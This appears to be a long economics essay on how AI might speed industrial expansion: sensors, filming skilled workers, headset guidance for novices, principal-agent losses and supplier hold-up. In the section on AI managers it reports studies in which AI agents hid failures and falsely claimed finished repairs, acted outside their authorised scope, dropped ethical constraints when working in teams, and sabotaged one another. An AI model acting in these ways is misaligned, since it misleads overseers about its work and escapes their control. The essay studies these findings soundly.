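Computer-controlled machine tools can usually log their running times, alarms and motor loads. These records show when a lathe stopped, but often not why. A 40-minute gap in the log could mean that the operator was waiting for a casting, looking for a clamp or talking to the foreman. An older lathe may record nothing until somebody fits sensors to it.

The cost of adding sensors depends on the age of the machines and how easily they connect to the firm's software. In a made-up example, the pump factory fits sensors to 200 old machines at $1,500 each, including labour and wiring, for a total of $300,000. It also loses some output if it has to stop each machine for half a shift. A new plant could order machines with the sensors already fitted. Connecting the records can be a larger job than collecting them, especially when they are in many formats, as the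 shipyards' data were.

Sensors are most useful when the person who needs a fact is somewhere else. If a lathe breaks down, the foreman standing beside it learns nothing from an alert. But if managers at an assembly plant 200 miles away would otherwise hear about the breakdown in the next day's report, the alert gives them a day to rearrange the plant's work. Factories with good foremen may therefore gain little from using alerts in their own buildings and more from passing news to other firms faster.

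Recording what skilled hands do is harder, but companies have begun to film manual work on a large scale, mainly to train robots.

| Collection | Hours of video | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Real factory work, filmed with a single worn camera |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Paid shifts in 11 countries, filmed with a six-camera hat, with head and hand positions in three dimensions |
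| HubEgo-100K | 10,124 | Skilled trades such as bricklaying, wiring and engine repair |

The details of Egocentric-10K come from *Zeva-Ego* (2026), which also notes that the dataset's public release lacks hand positions matched to the video. Hughes, Ali and colleagues designed the 250-gram hat described in *RoboCap-10k* (2026) partly to fill that gap. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes the first part of a collection that its makers plan to extend to 100,000 hours.

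RoboCap-10k contains 10,000 hours of video covering 2,000 tasks, or about five hours per task. A factory with 200 workers wearing camera hats would record that much in little more than a week, so collecting enough video should not be a serious obstacle for a large manufacturer if the workers agree to wear the hats. But cameras don't measure how hard a fitter presses or what she feels when the shaft seats.

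### How much skill can models recover?

Written instructions can leave out something essential without anyone noticing. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, then a new kind of gas laser. He found that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, though contact alone was sometimes not enough. For example, one wire had to be short, but early builders didn't know its length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it.

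The workers who first made Fogbank, a secret material for American nuclear warheads, also could not have explained what mattered, because they did not know. When the government tried to make Fogbank again after a long break, the new batches failed. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in a raw material, which modern cleaning removed. Chemical records of the old batches might have revealed this, but even a perfect video of the workers would not have.

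AI might notice more than an interviewer does. In *Anomalous Frame Detection by Grouping Frame Similarities between Two Videos*, Sakai, Cao and Kimura (2026) try to find what experts do differently from the manual by comparing a video of someone following the manual with a video of expert-style work. Their program captions every frame, measures how similar the captions are, and flags frames with no close match in the other video. In one pair, the worker in the expert version checks the connected equipment before switching off a breaker.

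The program often found roughly the right moment in the video. The stretches it flagged overlapped the correct ones by 67%, compared with 7% to 16% for other methods. For example, if an action lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the program flags seconds 10 to 25, the overlap is 10 seconds out of 15, or 67%.

The test was easy in other respects. There were only 11 pairs of videos, and operators had staged the differences. Each pair contained at most one extra or missing step, and the program was told in advance whether to look for an extra step or a missing one. Sakai and colleagues chose its sensitivity setting using the same 11 pairs, and the settings on either side gave only about 55%. The method also ignores speed and timing, which may be a large part of a skill. It can't distinguish a clever shortcut from a bad habit, so when an expert skips checking that a door is closed, someone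 still has to find out whether the check was necessary.

*Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to turn repair videos into structured descriptions that a computer can search. The paper reports more complete descriptions, but it used instructional videos as a substitute for factory work. These are probably easier for AI to describe than a film of a silent machinist, because the people in them are trying to explain what they are doing.

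The best results come from outside manufacturing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 conversations in which children made mistakes in mathematics, with replies from novice and expert tutors. The model wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow, then replied to new mistakes using either those steps or a framework that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors.

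Answers based on the model's steps scored about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale than answers based on the interviews. This advantage disappeared when the model wrote its steps without seeing the conversations. The model had therefore learned something from the experts' behaviour that they had not put into words, as Polanyi would have predicted. Novice tutors also did better with the model's steps than with the experts' own.

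But the answers improved mostly in how caring and human they sounded, and the gain in usefulness was small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, though Cho and colleagues checked a sample against human tutors. The larger difficulty is that the text gave the model a complete record of what a tutor does, whereas a recording of a fitter leaves out how the shaft feels.

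AI could probably find missing steps in a production ramp-up procedure fairly soon, at least if experienced workers check its suggestions. Recovering a skill that depends on touch seems much further away. None of these studies measured whether a factory made more goods or started sooner.

### Known and uncertain methods

How much local knowledge matters also depends on how well people already understand the work. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central direction suits standardised work and catching up with others, but does badly when nobody knows which technology will succeed. The Soviet Union put the first person into space, then fell behind in computers. Western Europe's coordinated economies grew quickly after the Second World War while they could copy existing methods, but later struggled to develop new ones. In Japan, about two-thirds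 of industrial research went into improving processes, and by 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. Japan lost ground when innovation moved to software.

This history can't prove that central direction caused either the successes or the failures, because countries differ in too many other ways. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) finds that planned economies have usually been worse than markets at innovating and reacting to rapid change. He accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work, but expects it to have economic and political drawbacks.

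A ramp looks like a good case for central direction under Frey's distinction, because the customer has chosen the product and engineers at one plant can copy another. Japan's success with process improvement is also encouraging, since this is most of what a factory does once production has started. But Japanese coordination left some decisions to workers. Toyota, for example, let assembly-line workers stop the line when they noticed a fault.

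A rapid expansion also brings many of the changes that Hayek thought created economic problems. New suppliers miss deliveries, new workers make unfamiliar mistakes and customers change the design. The Controlled Materials Plan coped with this fairly well, probably because it left the details to agencies and contractors. AI would probably let central planners decide more than they did then, but the people making the parts would still need the authority to depart from the plan.

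A larger share of the work would be uncertain in an industrial explosion than in most wartime production increases. Another factory for an existing pump can mostly use known methods, but staff at the first factory to build a new type of robot have to work out their own. If the design changes every few months, much of what they learn may be out of date before a second factory can copy it.

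## AI guidance for inexperienced workers

A factory that films its skilled workers could use much the same equipment to have AI instruct new ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect this kind of AI-directed labour to come first in an industrial explosion. It would matter most when a factory is ramping up production and hiring people faster than it can train them.

Suppose a new worker in the pump factory has to fit a bearing into a housing. The guidance would work roughly as follows:

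1. A camera on her headset films the bench, and software identifies the parts and follows her hands.
2. An AI model compares the video with a plan of the job, which lists the steps and which of them must come first.
3. The headset gives her the next step, by voice or by highlighting the right bearing.
4. The model checks the result. If she is holding the bearing backwards, she gets a warning before she presses it in.
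5. If a part is missing, the system suggests other work or calls a supervisor.

Researchers have built most of these pieces. *Augmented Assembly* (2026) combines object recognition with hand tracking to adapt the instructions to the worker. *RegulAR* (2026), which was tried on short cooking tasks, keeps a graph of the steps instead of relying only on written instructions. Software can use the graph to work out whether doing step 4 before step 3 is harmless or a mistake in a particular job.

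The checking has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a pump takes 40 steps and a new worker gets one step in a hundred wrong. Over 100 pumps she makes 40 mistakes. If the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the correct steps, she gets 36 useful warnings and about 79 false ones. She might reasonably start to ignore all the warnings.

An inexperienced worker can rely on AI guidance for what to do next, such as which bearing to use, which way round it goes and how tight the bolts should be. Guidance can't give the worker steady hands, a feel for when a bearing is going in crooked, or the speed to do the job in one minute instead of three. Those mostly come with practice, though better tools can supply some of them. For example, a press with a force sensor could stop before a crooked bearing does any damage.

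### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on work in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

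Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). So few people finished that this difference is weak evidence, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it.

They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a loss and a doubling, which is the gain Davidson and Hadshar expect from more productive workers. Success rate also differs from output per worker. The most encouraging result is that a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them,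 though they rarely finished.

The trial tested a chatbot that people had to question, not a system that watched them work. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so the models had only these beginners' descriptions of what was on the bench. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may need interfaces that show them what to do, such as augmented reality (AR), in which a headset lays pictures and text over the wearer's view.

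AI models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The models used in the trial often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Better answers would help less where workers struggled with the manual skill a task required.

### Headsets compared with paper

AR has done better in a short test of assembly. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) reports an experiment with 29 scrub nurses, who prepare and hand over instruments during operations. Each nurse worked through a simulated operation with both a paper manual and a headset that showed animated instructions. They were faster with the headset, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The type of guidance explained about 11% of the variation in times not explained by other factors in the analysis. The nurses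 rated their mental effort at an average of 76 out of 100 with the manual and 43 with the headset.

The nurses who benefited had used those instrument sets in real operations fewer than four times. Some had decades of experience, so the relevant inexperience may be with a particular product rather than with the trade. During a rapid expansion, guidance could therefore also help skilled people, such as a car mechanic who moves to aircraft engines. But if three or four uses are enough to learn the job, the benefit might last only a few days in a factory that makes the same thing all day.

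People also differ widely in how quickly they get through good instructions. In *Beyond Static Instruction* (2026), 36 people took the same AR lesson in controlling a robot. They rated the system highly, but the fastest needed 14 minutes and the slowest 33. The researchers want to add AI agents that adapt the lesson to each learner. This could help the slowest learners if they were confused, but less so if they understood the steps and were clumsy with the controls.

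Guidance can fail badly when neither the worker nor the camera has a clear view. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and repaired products using instructions that AI had rewritten for them, and less than half of the work was accurate. Some apps reported that a photograph was cut off without explaining how to retake it. Sighted workers could correct many such errors, but a fitter reaching inside a pump housing may be unable to see or photograph the work.

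### Evidence from customer service

Larger studies exist for work done on a screen, where the software already has a full record of the job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and the quality of their work improved, while the best agents became slightly faster and slightly worse.

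A randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with an AI assistant finished chats sooner and got higher customer ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents handled several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted how they switched between them.

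A factory could easily make the same mistake in judging a headset. New workers might assemble pumps faster and say they felt more confident while just as many pumps leaked, so the factory would have to count the leaks. It might also be better to let its best fitters work without the headset.

The average gain in these studies could still understate the gain in a ramp, where more of the workers are beginners. For example, experienced workers might make 10 parts an hour and new ones 6, with guidance raising the new ones to 8.

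| Share of workers who are new | Parts per hour from 100 workers, without guidance | With guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 980 | 2% |
| 80% | 680 | 840 | 24% |

The numbers are invented, but the American aircraft industry grew so fast after 1940 that the second row probably fits it better. Guidance would then help much more than in an ordinary year, although a 24% gain is still far from a doubling.

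### Machinists in thirty days

Some manufacturers claim to have already shortened training greatly. Hadrian, an American company that machines parts for rockets, ships and aircraft, says in *The Future of American Production* that its software platform, Opus, trains factory technicians "in 30 days or less". The company gives no evidence there for the claim.

The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because a technician is not necessarily a machinist. New technicians at Hadrian usually do the work before and after machining, according to the company's job advertisement *Factory Technician*. They saw metal to size, assemble cutting tools, mark and pack finished parts, and make small corrections by hand. Hadrian asks for machining experience from people who set up and run the computer-controlled (CNC) machines, according to another advertisement, *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators*.

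The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* lists long-term on-the-job training for these trades, which the Department of Energy's *Career Map* defines as a year or more. Trainees often start by operating machines and gradually take on harder work. The month of training for Hadrian's entry-level jobs is therefore not directly comparable to the year or more for a machinist.

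The think tank American Compass interviewed Hadrian's staff for a case study of the company's training. New technicians spend 30 days rotating through the factory and attending classes in subjects such as measuring and reading blueprints, then usually work under a production supervisor. The programme has 11 full-time staff, about half of them with a background in teaching. Hadrian hired only 45 technicians from 893 applicants in 2025, so it could choose people likely to learn quickly.

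The case study supports the 30-day schedule, but gives no figures for output or scrapped parts and no comparison with people trained without Opus. Nobody outside the company appears to have published such a comparison either. Much of the success could come from the teachers. One Hadrian director told American Compass that new employees mainly needed to learn to treat work as a place to learn, and that trainers had to explain why showing up on time matters. The company was hiring 10 to 20 technicians a month for its second factory and expected to double its training staff within the year. So expansion still uses up the time of experienced people, which is the Penrose problem, though Hadrian has moved some of the work from supervisors to specialist trainers.

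Intensive teaching can shorten training considerably. The Department of War's *DOW-Funded Manufacturing Skills Training Hits 1,000th Graduate Milestone* describes a course in Virginia that prepares adults for defence manufacturing in four months. IALR, the institute that runs the course, reports in *ATDM Graduates Are Powering America’s Maritime Industrial Base* that 82% of students graduate and that 75% to 85% go straight into jobs in the industry. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how productive the graduates are. To find out what Opus adds, Hadrian would have to train some new technicians with the same teachers but without the software.

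Software could also shorten training by making decisions for the machinist. The company CloudNC set out to automate the programming of CNC machines. Its co-founder told Fortune (2025) that this was hard because a machine may have hundreds of cutting tools, each of which can move at any speed and angle, while metal chips build up and the part heats and vibrates. The software took eight years to develop. If the software works well, a new operator could start with less knowledge of cutting speeds, but someone would still have to clamp the part firmly and notice when a cut sounds wrong.

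### What wartime factories had already done

American aircraft makers faced the same problem after 1940, with millions of parts to make and few people who knew how. They changed the jobs to suit the workers, breaking assembly into short, simple steps and relaxing tolerances where they could. They mounted parts on rotating jigs so that workers didn't have to reach or climb. Counterweights supported the rivet guns, so one person could do riveting that had needed two. Women, most of them new to factory work, eventually made up about 40% of the workforce.

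This redesign dealt with both kinds of skill. The jobs were short, so workers had little to remember, and the jigs and counterweights made up for weak or unsteady hands. A headset would also leave workers little to remember, but it can't make up for weak or unsteady hands.

Splitting a job among workers also reduces how much guidance can help. Suppose assembling a pump takes one person a full day and 120 steps, and a beginner remembers a step after doing it ten times. If 20 workers each build whole pumps, they do every step once a day and need reminders for ten days. If they instead form a line and do six steps each, they still make 20 pumps a day, but each worker repeats his steps 20 times and knows them by lunchtime on the first day. A headset could save days of confusion for workers building whole pumps, but only a few hours for workers on the line.

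For the same reason, guidance alone is unlikely to produce a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar base their figure partly on studies of how much workers differ within the same firm. Most of those workers presumably know the steps of their jobs already, so the differences between them probably come more from speed, dexterity and effort. An AI system might still help by pointing out wasted movements, but the experiments above mostly tested instructions rather than this kind of coaching.

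AI could have helped catch errors in wartime factories. At one Ford aircraft-engine plant, about 3,000 of the 15,500 workers were inspectors. If cameras and software had done all the inspections and the inspectors had moved to production, the plant would have had 24% more production workers. This is an upper limit, because many inspections needed a gauge or a test run, and the extra workers would have needed machines.

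Guidance would probably help most where managers could not split the work into smaller tasks. Splitting a job takes planning, special tooling and a large number of identical products. Early in a ramp the jigs may not be ready. A design change makes the old routine wrong, but a headset could show workers the new steps the next morning. Workers at the modification centres had to make different changes to each batch of planes. Repair crews and toolmakers also rarely do the same job all day, and toolmakers were among the scarcest workers of the war. A headset could have shown a beginner which cut to make next on a die, but he would still have needed practice to make it accurately.

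## Whether AI agents would end shirking and false reporting in production

An AI can instruct a fitter through a headset to test every seal, but she may skip the test when nobody is checking. Her foreman may then report that all the seals passed, because a delay would count against him. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts for another person but has different aims and better information. Some people who expect cheap AI labour also expect it to remove this problem, because an AI manager would have no career to protect.

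### How much each level of management loses

The pump factory can lose output in three ways. Workers hold back effort that their foremen can't see, and managers slant their reports to make themselves look good. Orders also get distorted as they are passed down, even when everybody is honest. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people in turn copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

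The economist Oliver Williamson built a simple model of these losses in 1967. Suppose a share *a* of what a manager intends survives each time an order passes down one level. After *n* levels, the share that survives is

*a*^*n*

A company with 100,000 workers, in which each manager oversees ten people, has five levels below its head. If each level preserves 90% of the intended result, only 59% remains after all five, compared with 95% if each level preserves 99%. The possible gain from AI therefore depends on how much of the intended result companies lose now.

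| Share surviving each level now | Share surviving five levels | Output if AI raises *a* to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 2.9 times as much |
| 0.90 | 59% | 1.6 times as much |
| 0.96 | 82% | 1.2 times as much |

If the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run organisations all came from this source, it would require something like the first row. Binder's gain of one-sixth fits the last row. Williamson took *a* as given, so his model can't show which is right. But Canbäck notes in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* that around 2002 some American companies were very large, though none had more than ten levels. With *a* at 0.8, a company with ten levels would keep only 11% of what its head intended, and smaller competitors should have beaten it easily. Large companies probably lose much less than a fifth at each level, or they correct many of the losses, for example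 when the head visits a plant and counts the pumps.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that Williamson's model doesn't explain where the losses come from. He describes a later model, by Calvo and Wellisz, that attributes part of them to shirking. In a simplified version, a worker earns $200 a day but loses that day's pay if a supervisor catches him idling. If the chance of a check is 30%, idling costs him $60 on average. An owner who hires more workers can check each of them less often, so she hires supervisors, who can also shirk and need checking themselves. Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly, but other economists have since studied what happens when a supervisor and a worker agree to hide the idling and share the benefit.

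### The case for the fully automated firm

Aligned AI agents, meaning ones that do what the people they work for intend, could reduce all of these losses. If cameras and software checked every worker's output, idling would cost a worker close to the full $200. An AI supervisor would have no use for a share of the worker's pay, so the two could not make a deal. It would not want a promotion either, so it would gain nothing by hiding a late delivery. Firms could record every message and decision, and a second AI system could read the whole record overnight, whereas human auditors usually read a sample.

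The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the strongest version of this argument in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would share one aim, so there would be "no principal-agent problem". They could also pass their internal representations directly to each other instead of writing reports, which Patel thinks would end almost all miscommunication. In Williamson's terms, *a* would be very close to 1.

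AI could also reduce the number of levels. If each AI manager could oversee 100 people instead of ten, the company with 100,000 workers would need three levels instead of five. With *a* still at 0.9, it would achieve 73% of the intended result instead of 59%. Human managers who take on more people usually have less time for each, but a firm could give an AI manager more computing power to supervise the extra people.

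Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work. He thinks a firm's internal plans would still need an outside check from profits and losses. In a footnote, he also makes a large exception to his claim about the principal-agent problem, saying it would get worse between shareholders and AI managers because the managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing.

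### When the goal leaves something out

Even a perfectly obedient agent needs a good description of what its owner wants. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model of workers with several tasks to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Suppose a factory pays a fitter $10 for each pump she assembles, whether or not it leaks, and she can assemble four an hour.

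| How she spends eight hours | Pumps assembled | Pumps that leak | Good pumps | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven assembling, one testing | 28 | 1 | 27 | $280 |
| Eight assembling | 32 | 8 | 24 | $320 |

The worker earns $40 more by skipping the tests, and the factory gets three fewer good pumps. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) says the factory can correct this by paying more for testing or less for assembly. If testing is hard to measure, a flat wage may be best, although it gives her less reason to work fast. His real examples include Wells Fargo, where staff faked their results, and the BP oil spill, which he attributes to strong incentives for output at the expense of safety.

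An aligned AI agent would work hard without a bonus, so a factory could get the same effort without the risk of rewarding the wrong task. But somebody would still have to decide what to ask for. An agent told to make as many pumps as possible might skip the tests without being lazy or dishonest. A capable agent would probably guess that the factory's owner doesn't want leaking pumps, but it would be harder to guess how many late deliveries she would accept to prevent one leak, and she may not have decided.

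Rapid expansions make this worse because their targets are often simple counts. American aircraft makers neglected spare parts when the government pressed them to deliver complete planes. AI managers with the same target might have neglected spare parts even more thoroughly.

### False reports without a career motive

AI agents already make false reports, even though they have no careers to protect. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (December 2025) describes a test of 11 widely used agents on simple tasks, such as finding and reading files, with obstacles that stopped them from finishing. It reports that deception was common among all 11. Without being asked to deceive, they hid failures or claimed to have done things they had not done.

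Incentives make false reporting by AI agents more common, according to *DecepEval* (2026). In one of its cases, an agent correctly diagnosed a software fault and proposed a repair. It then falsely claimed to have finished the repair and passed all the tests. A foreman who reports untested seals as tested does much the same. The software claim is easier to catch because a computer can check whether the tests ran, whereas an auditor might have to test the seals.

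More serious cases have occurred outside honesty tests. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, a leading laboratory, acted outside their authorised scope, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Using one AI system to check another helps only if the checker looks for the right things. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents in different roles on 12 tasks where the business goal conflicted with ethical rules. In one task, a software team had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

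With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Managing agents split the work into narrow pieces, and the agents doing each piece tended to drop constraints their instructions did not mention. Reviewing agents often just ran the existing tests and approved the work. The loss of constraints resembles the blurring of orders in Williamson's model. In a factory, the missing constraint could be a tolerance on a drawing.

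Better individual agents don't reliably make a better organisation. In the ten consulting tasks, working as an organisation lowered the ethics score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 with Opus 4.1, but by less than 0.05 with the newer Opus 4.5. In a task about recommending news articles, however, the gap between organisations and single agents did not shrink.

### How well AI agents work in teams

Patel's firm depends on thousands of agents working together, which current agents often do badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. Letting the agents send messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents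 broke promises to each other and made claims about their code that their partners could not check.

Newer models still achieve much less when each agent serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had 4 to 16 simulated researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, much as wartime programmes shared too little aluminium. When each researcher had a separate agent, the team achieved less than half as much as a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

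Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether agents share what they know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that would point to the right one if the group combined them.

| Task | Agents in the team | Model | One agent | Team |
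|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two features to a program (Khatua and colleagues) | 2 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% succeed | about 25% |
| Choose an option from scattered facts (Anthropic) | 4 | Claude Mythos 5 | nearly 100% correct | about 85% |
| Share a computing budget (Paliskara and colleagues) | 4–16 | Claude Opus 5 | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Merge software repairs before a deadline (Paliskara and colleagues) | 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
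| Fit urgent patients into a full clinic (Paliskara and colleagues) | 17–52 | Claude Opus 5 | 84% succeed | 71% |

On tasks like the hiring one, Mythos 5 was a large improvement over the other models, which scored only 17% to 36% as teams. Splitting up the facts can hurt bigger teams much more. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports that teams of two lost 15% to 49% of a single agent's success rate, while teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks.

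These comparisons are somewhat unfair to teams, because one agent could handle the whole job in each case. No single agent could run a national aircraft programme at a useful speed, so the alternative to an AI team would be a human organisation, which also loses information. None of the tests compares AI teams with human ones.

Teams do better when the work splits into independent parts. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security faults in 15 software projects, with a shared forum for exchanging findings. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 faults, and they built tools and specialised without being told to. Agents that did not communicate found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computing and searched a smaller area. In the area that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of faults per unit of computing.

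Much of the work in a ramp is harder to divide, because a change to a pump housing also changes its die, its gauge and the parts that bolt onto it. Anthropic tested something closer to this kind of work by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Older models produced many pieces of code that conflicted and never went into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work, and even their games were poor.

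Identical copies of an AI agent may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human managers tend to make different ones. When 30 agents started the game simultaneously, 18 chose exactly the same name for their part of the project. Duplicate names are easy to fix, but if one copy misreads a tolerance, copies in fifty factories may misread it the same way on the same day.

Simple changes often recovered the lost performance. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95%, above the single coordinator's rate. In the software task, a team with a leader, an agreed order of priority and an instruction to drop the last repair achieved 97% of the best possible value. But the researchers needed a different remedy for each task, and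 giving one agent sole control of the final order barely helped groups sharing a food order or a booking.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train agents for teamwork instead of relying on clever instructions. This seems likely because firms would pay for agents that work well together, and the newest models in Anthropic's tests already cooperate better in several ways. Current failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often AI teams will fail in a few years.

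### Agents that serve different people

Better teamwork among AI agents would not settle whose aims they should serve. A Soviet plant manager who hid spare capacity to protect his bonus could have used an AI agent to do it. An agent working for him would have written more convincing reports, and he would have had good reason to keep the planners' agent away from the shop floor. Patel's copies avoid this conflict only because one owner controls all of them.

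The users in the shared-budget test had no reason to lie, because the researchers valued each job by the importance the user's message conveyed. Their agents still did much worse than the coordinator. American supply officers, by contrast, overstated how much steel they needed, so giving each officer an agent could produce a worse result than the test did.

Agents with conflicting orders may also fight. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another, and they began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. A truce stops the damage, but somebody still has to choose the language. Likewise, agents working for different firms could each be loyal and still bargain hard over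 the price of castings.

Human workers would also remain for some time. In *Looking back from 2041*, a speculative scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies automate their management years before cheap general-purpose robots replace most manual workers. Those workers could still hold back effort on anything cameras miss, such as teaching a newcomer or mentioning a strange noise in a gearbox. Rewarding only what cameras record might make them do less of this unrecorded work.

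A rough calculation shows how much the gain from AI managers depends on their alignment. In the company with five levels, four of the handoffs are between managers and the last is from foremen to workers. Suppose aligned AI managers raise *a* to 0.99 for the first four, while the last stays at 0.9. Then 86% of the intended result survives, compared with 59% under human managers, so output rises by almost half. If the agents instead report unfinished work as finished, and *a* is only 0.85 at each of the four handoffs, 47% survives, which is less than under human managers.

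The gain also depends on agents passing on constraints and sharing facts, which takes competence as much as good intentions. If AI inspection raised the last handoff to 0.95 too, 91% would survive, but only if the inspection reports were honest. These figures leave out the step from the owners to the head of the company. If the owners ask for the wrong thing, or can't tell whether they are getting what they asked for, the managers below will carry out the wrong plan more faithfully.

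## Contracts with suppliers

Even if every manager in the pump factory were honest, the factory would still buy its castings, bearings and motors from other firms. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find suppliers, bargain with them, write contracts and check that they deliver. Economists call these transaction costs, and AI agents could plausibly reduce most of them. But in a rapid expansion suppliers also have to decide whether to build new capacity, and that depends on what they expect their customers to do years later.

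### Why a supplier hesitates

Suppose a foundry needs a $5 million casting line that is useful only for making one factory's pump housings. The factory agrees to buy 150,000 housings at $100 each. Each costs the foundry $60 to make, so it would earn $6 million over production costs, or $1 million after paying for the line.

Once the line is built, the foundry could sell it for only $1 million, so the factory can refuse to pay more than $70. The foundry accepts because it earns $1.5 million that way, more than it would get by selling the line, but it ends up worse off than if it had never built the line. Economists call this problem hold-up, and Oliver Williamson made it central to the study of contracts. A contract gives some protection, but the factory could still find a fault in the housings that the contract doesn't clearly define.

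| After the foundry builds the line | Foundry's profit |
|---|---|
| The factory buys every housing at $100 | +$1 million |
| The factory forces the price down to $70 | −$3.5 million |
| The factory cancels before the first delivery | −$4 million |

If the foundry sees more than a 22% chance of being squeezed, it should not build the line. A 20% chance of cancellation is also enough to stop it, even if the factory is honest and cancels only because it runs out of customers. A supplier can also hold up a buyer that depends on it alone.

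### The aircraft contracts of summer 1940

In June 1940 the US Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 military planes. Seven weeks later the Secretary of War testified that his department had signed contracts for only 33 of them, according to Allen's (1944) study for the War Production Board, *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*. The Air Corps had enough people to do the paperwork, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that its officers had been ready to negotiate since 15 June.

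The manufacturers objected first to the limit on profits, which Congress lowered on 28 June from 12% of cost to 8%. They said that they couldn't estimate the cost of mass-producing new types while wages and material prices were rising. The limit capped what a firm could gain by overestimating its costs, but not what it could lose by underestimating them. If a firm agreed a price of $108,000 for a plane it expected to cost $100,000, and the plane cost $110,000, the firm lost $2,000. If the plane cost only $90,000, the firm could keep just $7,200 of the $18,000 difference between price and cost.

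They also objected to the tax rules, which would make them write off a new plant over 16 to 20 years. The head of the Air Corps had estimated that an aircraft factory would cost about $7 million. Over 20 years, its owner could deduct $350,000 a year from taxable profits. If the orders stopped after three years, the owner would have deducted about $1 million and be left with a factory nobody needed. The manufacturers wanted to write plants off over five years, or over the length of the emergency if that was shorter.

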